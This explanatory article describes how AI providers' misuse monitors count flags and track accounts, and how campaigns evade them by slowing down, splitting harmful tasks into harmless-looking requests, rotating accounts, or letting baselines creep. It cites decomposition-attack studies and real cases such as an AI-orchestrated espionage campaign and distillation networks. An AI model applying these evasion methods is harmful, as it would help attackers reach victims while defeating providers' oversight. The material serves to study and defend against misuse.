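# Misuse of AI services spread thin over time, requests and accounts, and how monitors detect it

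## How do monitors based on frequency and baselines work?

Companies that sell access to large language models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), forbid customers from using them for weapons development, hacking, fraud and similar ends. They enforce this ban with misuse monitors, which are software systems, backed by human reviewers, that examine customers' requests and the models' responses. Some requests are so plainly harmful that one is enough to act on. Most suspicious requests are less clear-cut, so the monitors act when suspicious events become frequent or when behaviour departs from what used to be normal.

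Misuse spread thin is activity that serves a harmful objective without setting off either kind of trigger. The person responsible may work slowly, ask for parts of a task instead of the whole, use many accounts, or change behaviour so gradually that the monitor's measure of normal shifts too. A campaign is all the activity that serves one harmful objective, however many sessions or accounts it uses. Much of what is known about this problem comes from banks and network-security teams, which have also had to deal with it.

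### The path of a request

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a fairly standard chain of safeguards for an imaginary developer. The first is the model itself, which the developer has trained to refuse requests that could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer also runs two classifiers, which are separate models that score text for signs of harm. One scores the request before the main model receives it, and the other scores the request and the answer together. Either one can block the exchange immediately, and it then logs the incident in an entry called a flag.

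The steps so far concern a single exchange, while the next ones depend on the account's history. If a user repeatedly makes suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends the account. If the requests continue, it sends a warning and then bans the account. When the logged incidents are serious enough, a person reads them and reports the user to the authorities.

Real systems follow roughly this order, with more stages. OpenAI's system card for its 2026 model GPT-5.6 (the safety document released with the model) describes a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower and more capable model classifies the response against a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. On a deliberately hard test set, the two stages together caught 94.8% of the risky biology examples and 80.6% of the risky cybersecurity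 ones. OpenAI also uses what it calls actor-level enforcement, in which accounts that reach defined risk thresholds go to a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI may then watch these accounts more closely, block more of their requests, or suspend or ban them.

OpenAI is less worried about missing a single bad answer because it expects that anyone pursuing a biological or chemical weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and that frequent refusals or bans would get in the way. This argument is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the account-level stage. It holds only if the repeated requests are flagged and the provider can tell that they come from the same person.

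Companies bring in human reviewers at different points. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including any pattern of behaviour over time, before the company decides on a ban. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, first has AI models review a sample of the customer's prompts and answers, then brings in people as necessary.

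### Why providers count

A rate trigger is a rule that acts when the number of suspicious events in a set period, called the window, reaches a threshold. For example, a system might suspend an account and send it to a human reviewer when the account collects five flags within a day. Here the window is one day and the threshold is five flags. This example is invented, because providers do not publish the exact rule that leads from flags to a suspension. The monitor in this example adds up evidence for each account, so the account is its unit of accumulation. The unit could also be a message, a session, a group of accounts or the whole service.

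The monitor waits for a fifth flag because one flag is weak evidence. Suppose the classifier has a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, meaning it wrongly flags that share of harmless requests. If a service has a million harmless users who each send fifty requests a day, it would log 50,000 mistaken flags daily. If a reviewer can read a hundred cases a day, the service would need 500 reviewers just for harmless conversations. The real cases would be hard to find among them because the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is low.

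In theory, counting greatly reduces wrongful suspensions. If the classifier's mistakes occur at random, a given harmless user has about a two in a billion chance of getting five of them in one day. Across the million users, the rule would suspend an innocent person roughly once every sixteen months.

In practice, a classifier's mistakes are correlated. A nurse who asks about overdoses, or an engineer who tests an employer's network for weaknesses, sends similar borderline requests all day, and a classifier that wrongly flags one will probably flag the next. Two in a billion is therefore far too optimistic, and the rule's errors will mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers, says the company's safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research, and the company runs a separate access programme for vetted security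 professionals.

There are few public figures on how often real monitors are wrong. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That percentage covers both harmful and harmless sessions, so it is not a false-positive rate, though if misuse is rare, most of the sessions that triggered the classifiers were presumably harmless.

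The figures for bans are larger and no easier to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. For the previous half-year, Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans. The ratio of overturned bans to appeals rose from about one in thirty to about one in ten. Anthropic clearly bans many accounts by mistake, but many people whose accounts were wrongly banned may never appeal, and the totals include bans unrelated to harmful requests, such as those for opening an account from an unsupported location.

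### Monitors with and without memory

The classifier in the example is a stateless monitor, which judges only the current request or conversation. Adding the five-flags rule produces a stateful monitor, which also uses evidence kept from earlier requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) says that standard monitors treat conversations in isolation. It proposes stateful defences that analyse a store of one user's past requests and answers, which goes well beyond counting flags.

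OpenAI now uses both kinds. On a 2026 help page, it gives two reasons why a request may have to wait for an extra safety check: the content of the request or response, or a high volume of recent requests on the same account that its systems identified as potentially risky. In the second case, the checks may run on every request from the account, even those on unrelated subjects, until the recent activity no longer meets the criteria and a temporary period runs out. New risky activity extends the period. The count also carries over between products, so activity in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, can affect the same person's requests in ChatGPT.

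Monitors that track activity over time need stored data, and providers limit how much they keep. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on its most capable models be kept for 30 days, citing attacks that span many requests as one reason. Anthropic deletes the data after that in almost all cases, which limits how far back an investigator can reread a conversation.

A fixed threshold treats every account alike, so it can wrongly suspend the network engineer, who averages three flags a day. A baseline trigger instead acts when behaviour departs far enough from what it has learned is normal. A simple baseline version of the five-flags rule would keep a running average of each account's daily flags and suspend the account when a day's count is five or more above that average. The engineer could then reach seven flags in a day without being suspended, while an account with no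 history of flags would still be suspended at five. The baseline could also cover an account's volume of requests, its hours or its usual subjects. Baseline triggers are harder to document among AI providers than rate triggers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft describe their account-level rules in terms of thresholds and recurring behaviour, and don't say whether they use learned baselines.

### What providers disclose about their thresholds

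OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft disclose little about their thresholds beyond the fact that they exist. OpenAI says in its developer guide that if an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high levels of risk, the organisation gets an error and a warning email. It loses access to the model if the requests continue past a further period, "usually seven days". Anthropic tells customers who connect their own software to Claude that it bases warnings on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across their entire account. Microsoft says its abuse monitoring considers how frequent and severe the harmful content is.

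Nobody outside these companies knows how many flags trigger action, how long the time windows are, how much more a severe flag counts than a mild one, or how often the rules catch innocent accounts. OpenAI says that the thresholds differ between products and will keep changing, and that it leaves details that could help attackers out of its public safety documents. Secrecy makes sense, since an adversary who knew a threshold would know exactly how much activity goes unpunished. But it also prevents outsiders from working out how large a campaign could stay under the thresholds.

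Which requests are counted together is better documented. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models may send thousands of people's requests through one account, and if OpenAI counted over the whole account, it could cut all of them off because of one person. OpenAI therefore lets such companies attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to every request, so that requests are counted per person. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them. If a company has not set them up, OpenAI may suspend the whole company's access rather than just one user's.

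### Four ways activity can fall below the rule

The five-flags rule rests on several assumptions about how misuse looks. Each way of spreading misuse thin breaks a different one.

Spreading activity over time is the simplest case. A campaign whose twenty flags would easily cross the threshold in one afternoon may never cross it if they are spread over several weeks. This breaks the assumption that harmful activity is dense enough to fit inside the window. Serious misuse takes many rounds of help, as OpenAI points out, so the total is likely to be large, but the rounds can be far apart. A longer window would catch more slow campaigns, but it would also catch more harmless users. In the service with a million harmless users, a threshold of five flags in thirty days would catch nearly 2% of them by chance alone, more than 18,000 people a month. The provider could raise the threshold to compensate,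 but would then miss smaller campaigns.

Dividing the task weakens the monitor more, because it removes the flags themselves. In a decomposition attack, someone divides a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable, then combines the answers. Brown and colleagues give the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and asked language models for cover letters and answers to interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same things. A matched benign request is an ordinary user's request for the same help that a campaign needs. Where one exists, a classifier has no good reason to flag either request. The five-flags rule depends on the harm showing in at least some individual requests. When it doesn't, the count stays at zero, and neither a longer window nor a lower threshold helps.

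A campaign can also run over several accounts. If five accounts have four flags each, none reaches the threshold, because the monitor counts flags per account, as if each actor had only one. The combined twenty flags would be strong evidence of misuse, but to add them up the provider needs linkage, meaning evidence that separate sessions or accounts belong to the same actor. OpenAI says it may ban a banned user's other accounts, which it can do only if it has found them. Without linkage, the provider could catch these five accounts only by lowering the threshold to four for everybody. That would affect more harmless users, and the same campaign could still avoid detection by using more accounts.

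The fourth way, baseline creep, works only against the version with a running average. If an account's flags rise slowly, the learned normal rises with them, and behaviour that was once flagged no longer is. For example, an account that averages no flags is suspended at five in a day, but once its average has crept up to four, the threshold is nine. The average is a sound baseline only if the account's past activity was innocent. The fixed rule does not have this weakness, although a provider that keeps raising the threshold to reduce its reviewers' workload can get the same result.

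One campaign can use several of these at once. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that steps its rules would allow individually can add up to a harmful operation when someone spreads them over several sessions, accounts or products, and says it assesses cybersecurity risk at the level of the whole operation or campaign. But the enforcement it goes on to describe publicly still starts from individual accounts that reach a threshold.

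## Can a harmful task be divided into requests that each look harmless?

A harmful task can often be divided into requests that each look harmless. Researchers have tested these decomposition attacks since 2024, and in most of their experiments a model that refused nearly every harmful task helped complete a good share of them when it received the pieces separately. How much the attacker gains is less clear, because in some experiments the attacker's own tools did almost as well without the model's help, and in others the model still refused many of the pieces.

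### Harm in the combination

A filter that checks one answer at a time can classify every answer correctly and still let a harmful result through. This line of research began with two papers from 2024. One of them, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, such as working malware, and either gets it or doesn't. An inferential adversary wants information and can piece it together from answers that are all permitted.

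Glukhov and colleagues measure an inferential adversary's success by the change in their beliefs. If the adversary gave the correct answer a probability p before the exchange and p′ after it, the leakage is p′ × log(p′/p). Multiplying by p′ makes a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 score about 1.98 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 score about 0.02, although both are ninefold and would score the same on the logarithm alone. This seems right, because someone who is 0.9% sure of an answer can't do much with it.

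Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a filter guarantees that no single answer leaks more than ε, then k answers together leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. That term can account for the entire leak. For example, a safe's code might be the digit-by-digit sum of two random numbers, ignoring carries. A thief learns nothing about the code from either number alone, so ε is zero, but can work out the code from both. Inspecting each answer separately would never find this leak.

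Even without the extra term, guaranteeing that leaks stay under the limit makes the service much less useful. One filter in the paper does this by withholding answers at random. If a single answer could leak one unit and the provider will tolerate one unit over a hundred answers, the filter can let through only one answer in a hundred, and honest users who ask the same questions lose 99% of the value too. The paper compares this with privacy research, where removing names from a dataset didn't make people anonymous because a combination of ordinary attributes could still identify them. The paper's measure is useful for thinking about the problem, but a provider couldn't easily use it for monitoring because it depends on what each user already knows and is secretly trying to find out.

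### A weak model and a strong one

Someone who collects harmless answers still has to turn them into something harmful. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that a second model can do this. In many harmful tasks, the difficult parts are harmless and only the easy parts are harmful. An attacker can give the difficult parts to a provider's strong model, whose safeguards don't fail, because it should answer these requests. The attacker can give the rest to a weaker open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching.

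In their best-known test, the researchers tried to produce programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote sound code, and Llama 2 70B, an open model, added the flaw. The pair succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, while neither model exceeded about 3% alone. Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, and Mixtral went from 25% to 31%. A language model wrote the test questions, another, GPT-4, marked the results, and no expert checked them.

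Both 2024 papers have a more basic problem, which is that an attacker has no reason to divide a task if the strong model will do all of it. Glukhov and colleagues took their questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Brown and colleagues later found that two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. They also found that strong models did not refuse requests for the example hacking scripts in Jones and colleagues' paper.

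### Measuring uplift

Brown and colleagues therefore built a benchmark from questions that a safe model refuses and a weak model gets wrong. On such questions they could measure uplift, which they define as the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with the strong model's help minus the share the weak model completes when asked directly:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where T is the set of tasks. The subtraction removes whatever the attacker could have done anyway.

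They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more dangerous, which gave 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 whose answers several strong models agreed on, then narrowed these to the 1,227 that Claude refused, and finally to those that small open models got wrong in at least four out of five runs. Removing near-duplicates left 50 biology questions. They made 15 cybersecurity questions the same way.

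GPT-5 scored 1.3% on the biology questions when asked directly, because it refused almost all of them. The score rose to 45.3% when Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, split each question into parts, sent the parts to GPT-5 and combined the answers. It rose to 50.6% after the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on only harmless material to split questions better. The best of four jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to break its own rules, scored 18.7%.

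The jump from 1% to 50% makes GPT-5's contribution look larger than it was. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, while guessing among the four options would score about 25%. The small model alone scored close to that, so the uplift is between 20 and 26 points. When the small model both divided the questions and answered the pieces itself, it scored between 27.6% and 33.2%. GPT-5 added roughly 15 to 20 points to that, or about eight to ten questions out of fifty.

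GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the pieces, so about half did not look harmless enough to get an answer. The attack still worked fairly well, but a provider with a rate trigger would have had many refusals to count.

Dividing the task helped most against the strictest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 64.7% when asked directly to about 80% when the task was divided. On the original WMDP questions, which models answer without refusing, dividing a question lowered accuracy. This is good evidence that the gain comes from avoiding refusals rather than from working through a problem in steps. The gains on the cybersecurity questions were smaller, partly because models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

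The uplift also shrinks when the attacker has a better open model. On its own, Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% on the biology questions, and it scored 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without that help.

### Agents and newer models

Later experiments replace quiz questions with tasks for agents, which are models that run commands and use other software over many steps. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used ten hard tasks from Cybench, a collection of exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of them alone. When it coordinated up to ten GPT-5.2 agents, each of which saw only its own piece of the task, it solved 36.7% with the pieces presented as ordinary engineering work and 40.0% without that disguise. Allowing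 twenty agents instead of ten lowered the rate to 20%, so more division is not always better. GLM-5, a much stronger coordinator, already solved 90% alone, which left little room for GPT-5.2 agents to improve the result.

Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, ran a more controlled test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They counted a task only if the strong model could solve it, the strong model refused the whole task under a strict safety instruction, and the weak model failed when it had the same software but could not consult another model. They then let the weak model question the strong one, with each question in a separate session that had no memory of the others. Besides Cybench, they used BountyBench, where the task is to produce a working attack on a known flaw in real software. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of those that qualified.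 The totals differ because each weak model failed on different tasks.

| Weak model | Cybench, GPT-5.5 helping | Cybench, Opus 4.8 helping | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 helping | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

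The researchers wrote the strict instruction themselves. Without it, and with OpenAI's safeguards still running, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 Cybench tasks when asked directly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that dividing a task can get past a refusal policy, but a real user would not have been refused on most of these tasks.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks that models do refuse. They wrote 253 harmful tasks for an agent inside a simulated company, such as falsifying audit records or altering invoices. A single capable agent did every piece of a task, and the researchers cleared its memory between pieces, so only its changes to the company's files and databases carried over. Six of the seven agents tested refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks. When the researchers divided the tasks, these six refused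 at least one piece in only 5.5% to 16.6% of them. The share of tasks they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Three safety classifiers, shown the pieces one at a time, each labelled about 97% of them harmless.

The newest models in that test, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, completed 48% and 43% of the divided tasks, compared with 68% for the older and smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The two newer models refused somewhat more often, but most of their failures were mistakes in carrying out the work, which the researchers attributed to overthinking. Such mistakes are not a dependable safeguard, since developers are trying to remove them.

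Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, found the opposite trend when the strong model only answered questions. They split each of 600 harmful aims into five sub-questions, varied which model answered them, and always used the same small model to combine the answers. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models' answers tended to be more useful for the harmful aim. Outright refusals made the attack less effective because they left little to combine, but partial refusals had much less effect. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the sub-questions, the highest share of the eight models, yet its combined answers were still competitive with the others. Language models judged the answers' usefulness, and nobody checked whether any of them would work.

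Liao and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why scale might matter. Let R be the chance that a model's combined answers amount to something forbidden, and R* the same chance for an ideal model that has learned its training data perfectly. They prove that

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

where k is the number of sub-questions and Δ is the model's excess loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the ideal model's. (This Δ has nothing to do with uplift.) As models improve, Δ shrinks and R has to move towards R*. If the training data lacks the ingredients for the harmful result, R* is low and a better model adds no danger. The bound is also very loose. With five sub-questions it reaches 1, and so rules nothing out, once the excess loss is 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) for a whole answer. Real models probably exceed that on any answer of a few hundred words, so the experiment is better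 evidence than the theorem.

### Which tasks divide well

A harmful task divides well when many people have legitimate reasons to ask about its hard parts, because most of the pieces then match benign requests. Russinovich and colleagues tested this in biology, on eight steps of a hypothetical weapons project. An expert wrote a 100-point marking scheme for each step. Consulting a strong model helped most on the steps that overlap with ordinary laboratory science. It helped little or not at all on steps close to the use of a weapon, where the questions revealed the purpose and GPT-5.5's classifiers tended to block more of them.

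Some harmful tasks have to be reworked before they can be divided into requests that look harmless. Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks from the start as chains of neutral steps, but a step often became recognisably harmful once it named a particular record and the change to make. They had to use another model to redistribute the details so that no step contained both the record and the change. Their success rates therefore apply to tasks designed to be divided, and would probably be lower for an arbitrary harmful task.

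Whether the later steps can be planned in advance also matters. On a set of twelve Cybench tasks, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues compared a fixed division, drawn up at the start, with one that the weak model revised after each answer. The fixed plan solved 27.8% and the adaptive one 63.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 41.7% when given the whole task, so the fixed plan did worse than not dividing the task at all. When someone breaks into a computer system, each result determines what to ask next, and sending all the requests at once leaves no chance to respond to the answers.

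Success depends heavily on whoever coordinates the work. In one BountyBench task, Russinovich and colleagues gave two weak models of similar size access to the same strong models. Gemma-4-31B sent three questions, tested each answer and completed the task. Muse-Glimmer-30B sent Claude between 18 and 27 questions per attempt and failed every time, partly because it kept sending questions about files that Claude could not open. Access to a strong model does not make up for poor planning, at least for models at this level. A skilled person could presumably coordinate better than either model, but these experiments did not include one.

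### From test scores to real harm

The biology results are the weakest evidence about real harm. The fifty multiple-choice questions test whether someone can recognise a correct statement, which is much easier than producing a working procedure, let alone carrying it out in a laboratory. The answer key is also uncertain. Brown and colleagues treated an answer as correct when several strong models agreed on it, including GPT-4.1, which wrote the questions. If those models make the same mistake, the benchmark counts a wrong answer as correct.

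Russinovich and colleagues scored full written plans instead, which are closer to what an attacker would need. The weak model averaged 62.3 points alone, 75.3 when given instructions for dividing the problem and information about the marking scheme, and 83.1 when it could also consult a strong model. Consulting the strong model therefore added 7.8 points, compared with 13 from the instructions and marking information. Grok-4.3 marked the plans and was also one of the two models consulted. Russinovich and colleagues say they don't know whether a higher-scoring plan means greater ability in practice. None of these studies had a person attempt the laboratory work, where a novice might fail for reasons that no written answer would fix.

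Cybersecurity tests are more convincing because a computer can check whether the attack worked. Capture-the-flag exercises still overstate an attacker's chances, since every exercise has a solution and no defender is watching. Most of the weak models succeeded less often on BountyBench, which uses real software.

The simulated company test comes closest to measuring actual harm. Kothamasu and colleagues checked most outcomes by inspecting the company's systems afterwards, so a completed task usually means the agent really changed the record or sent the file. In a real company, an attacker would first need access to those systems, and an auditor or a colleague might notice the change.

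## What has been observed on real AI services?

AI companies have caught campaigns that split their work into innocent-looking tasks and others that used thousands of accounts. Most of the published cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which report on misuse of their models several times a year. Almost all the cases with usable numbers involve distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Some of these campaigns had very low volume per account, but their total volume was large enough to stand out. Other kinds of misuse may not need such a large total.

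### The espionage campaign of 2025

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to target roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic discovered the attacks in mid-September 2025.

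The group had written software that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and handed them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the attack and combined the results from many sessions. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people mainly chose targets and approved the next stage. These attacks on real victims were similar in design to the decomposition experiments, which also used a coordinator outside the strong model.

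It is hard to tell how much dividing the work achieved by itself, because the operators also lied to Claude, saying that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic considers this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part.

Anthropic eventually detected the attack because of its persistence. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. At its peak, the group was sending thousands of requests, at several operations per second, a rate no human could match by hand. So although each request looked harmless, the campaign was not spread thin over time. A slower attack might have gone undetected for longer, but Anthropic has not said which monitor detected this one, at what level of activity, or how long it had been running by then.

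### Quieter campaigns

OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes the most extreme division of work over accounts. A Russian-speaking malware developer held one conversation per ChatGPT account, asked for one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. A rule that counts flags per account would find very few on each one. OpenAI found the accounts anyway, apparently while the malware was at an early stage, and credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process". It doesn't say how many accounts there were or how it linked them. Some requests were revealing on their own, such as one about exempting files from Windows' antivirus scanner, so OpenAI may have been able to spot accounts one at a time.

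OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes another case, in which ChatGPT refused a user's direct requests for malware. The user then asked for pieces of code that were harmless on their own, and probably assembled them elsewhere. The user had only a few accounts and kept returning to the same code across conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development. Recurring code can also help link accounts, since two unrelated customers rarely work on the same unpublished program.

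Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a case even closer to the decomposition experiments. An Iranian hacker used free accounts in 16 one-person organisations to build spyware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the hacker broke the projects into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. This fits what Kothamasu and colleagues measured, although Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those tasks.

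A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons also split its work so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests, and the group got as far as test-firing a rocket, apparently without success. A Russian procurement manager's requests were harder to catch by content, because price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches are everyday office work. But the same account also contained briefings that openly described how to get round European trade controls. Those briefings make the office work look very different, which is a good argument for judging an account's history as a whole.

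One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated political news. The person's software always requested the same package of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 packages, which is only three to four per account. A volume threshold low enough to flag these accounts would flag nearly everybody. But few honest customers would request exactly this package, so its appearance on 29 accounts is strong evidence that they are linked. Anthropic has since built detectors based on the operation's habits, though it doesn't say whether it found the accounts through the repeated format.

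Thieves can also hide in an innocent customer's account. A French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys (the credentials a customer's software uses to reach a model) and mixed the requests with the rightful owners' traffic. A baseline trigger should suit this case because an account's behaviour changes when a thief starts using it, but rotating among several keys makes the change to each one smaller.

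### Mass harvesting of answers

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic forbids others from distilling Claude without permission, and it does not sell access to Claude in China. Chinese developers have therefore used proxy networks, which control pools of accounts and relay many customers' requests through them.

Anthropic disclosed the first three campaigns in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected over 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

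The next disclosure was a June 10, 2026 letter to two US senators, in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of distillation. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the letter's figures as more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges between May and July, which it called the largest distillation campaign it had ever measured. It also said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February.

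Some of the traffic in the September disclosure consisted of ordinary requests from real people. Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A monitor that checks only for harmful content would have no reason to flag most of this.

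### Exchanges per account

Anthropic has published enough figures to estimate how busy the accounts were in four of these campaigns. The table shows the average number of exchanges per account per day.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, relay of customers' requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
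| Alibaba, average from the June letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Zhipu, one processing system | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |

The calculation assumes that every account was active every day, that all the exchanges came from the accounts listed, and that figures such as "almost 25,000" and "more than 1,500" are exact. The averages don't show how evenly the exchanges were spread across accounts, and a few accounts may have produced most of them.

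The first assumption is probably wrong for Alibaba, since only about 3,500 accounts were active on the busiest day. If a typical account lasted five days, about 2,800 of the 25,000 would have been active at any time, and each would have averaged 230 exchanges a day instead of 26. The figure for Zhipu, which sells its models abroad as Z.ai, could also be too low. It covers only a system for cleaning up Claude's recorded reasoning, and Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days. If the same 273 accounts sent all of those, each averaged about 1,100 a day.

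Moonshot's accounts averaged 56 relayed requests each over the ten days, which is low under almost any assumption. Even if each account was active for only one day, the average would be close to the fifty requests a day assumed for harmless users in the earlier example of a million-user service. The accounts may have handled more requests than this overall, because proxy networks often carry other customers' traffic too.

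An operator can keep lowering the volume per account by adding accounts, but the total stays the same. Alibaba's campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day across all its accounts, according to the June letter. Training on another model's answers requires a great many of them, so the operator cannot easily cut the total without defeating the campaign's purpose. Each additional account also needs a source, a payment method and a network connection. Spreading the work therefore replaces one kind of evidence, heavy use of a single account, with another, resemblance among thousands of accounts.

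A monitor can use that second kind of evidence only if it accumulates evidence across accounts. If it assesses each account separately, Moonshot's relay looks like 5,380 light users.

### What gave the accounts away

In the DeepSeek campaign disclosed in February, Anthropic noticed accounts with identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It thought DeepSeek was balancing its traffic across the accounts, partly to avoid detection. If so, the balancing also made the accounts somewhat easier to detect, because traffic from thousands of unrelated customers would not be so evenly divided.

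The prompts were another signal. Anthropic gives the example of a request for careful data analysis, which looks benign on its own but becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations that all exercise the same narrow ability. The Bangladeshi case also involved a repeated request, but that request was unusual enough for a handful of copies to be informative.

Anthropic also compared internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts, which helped it connect the accounts and identify the company responsible. Moonshot had used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation, but the metadata of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic checked the timing against the company's published product plans. It detected that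 campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic released a new Claude model in the meantime, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

None of these signals requires any single message to be harmful, so they can catch activity that a content classifier would pass. Innocent customers can also trigger them. Employees of one company may share a payment card, an office network and a prompt template, and a class of students may all submit the same exercise on the same evening. Anthropic does not publish how often its tools for detecting coordination group innocent customers together.

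Operators sometimes revealed their activities or identities in what they typed. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users who wrote social media posts for a covert campaign that probably served Chinese provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which described how they kept their social media accounts separate to hide their coordination from platforms. Iranian propagandists whom Anthropic banned had hidden their location but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. More careful operators may be missing from the reports because they avoided such mistakes.

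### Banning accounts and banning networks

Alibaba's campaign shows the limits of banning accounts. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to a specific organisation, so it can act against everything the organisation controls instead of removing accounts one at a time. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity. It is unclear whether these measures keep an organisation out for longer, because Anthropic describes individual cases but gives no overall figures on how often or how soon banned networks return.

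Attribution is difficult because a single proxy network can serve several actors. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools had also relayed requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February, Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. So even when Anthropic correctly links two accounts to the same network, different people may have written the requests.

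Many of the unrelated customers are ordinary people. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists students, professors, programmers and hobbyists among those who pay resellers for access they cannot buy directly in China. Some resellers sell records of these conversations to model developers as a sideline. Uren expects government action to have little effect, because reselling is profitable and distillation is only an offshoot of it. If so, providers will keep finding distillation mixed with a lot of harmless use. That use also breaks Anthropic's regional rules, but a ban on the whole network does not distinguish students doing homework from an industrial distillation campaign.

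### Biology and fraud

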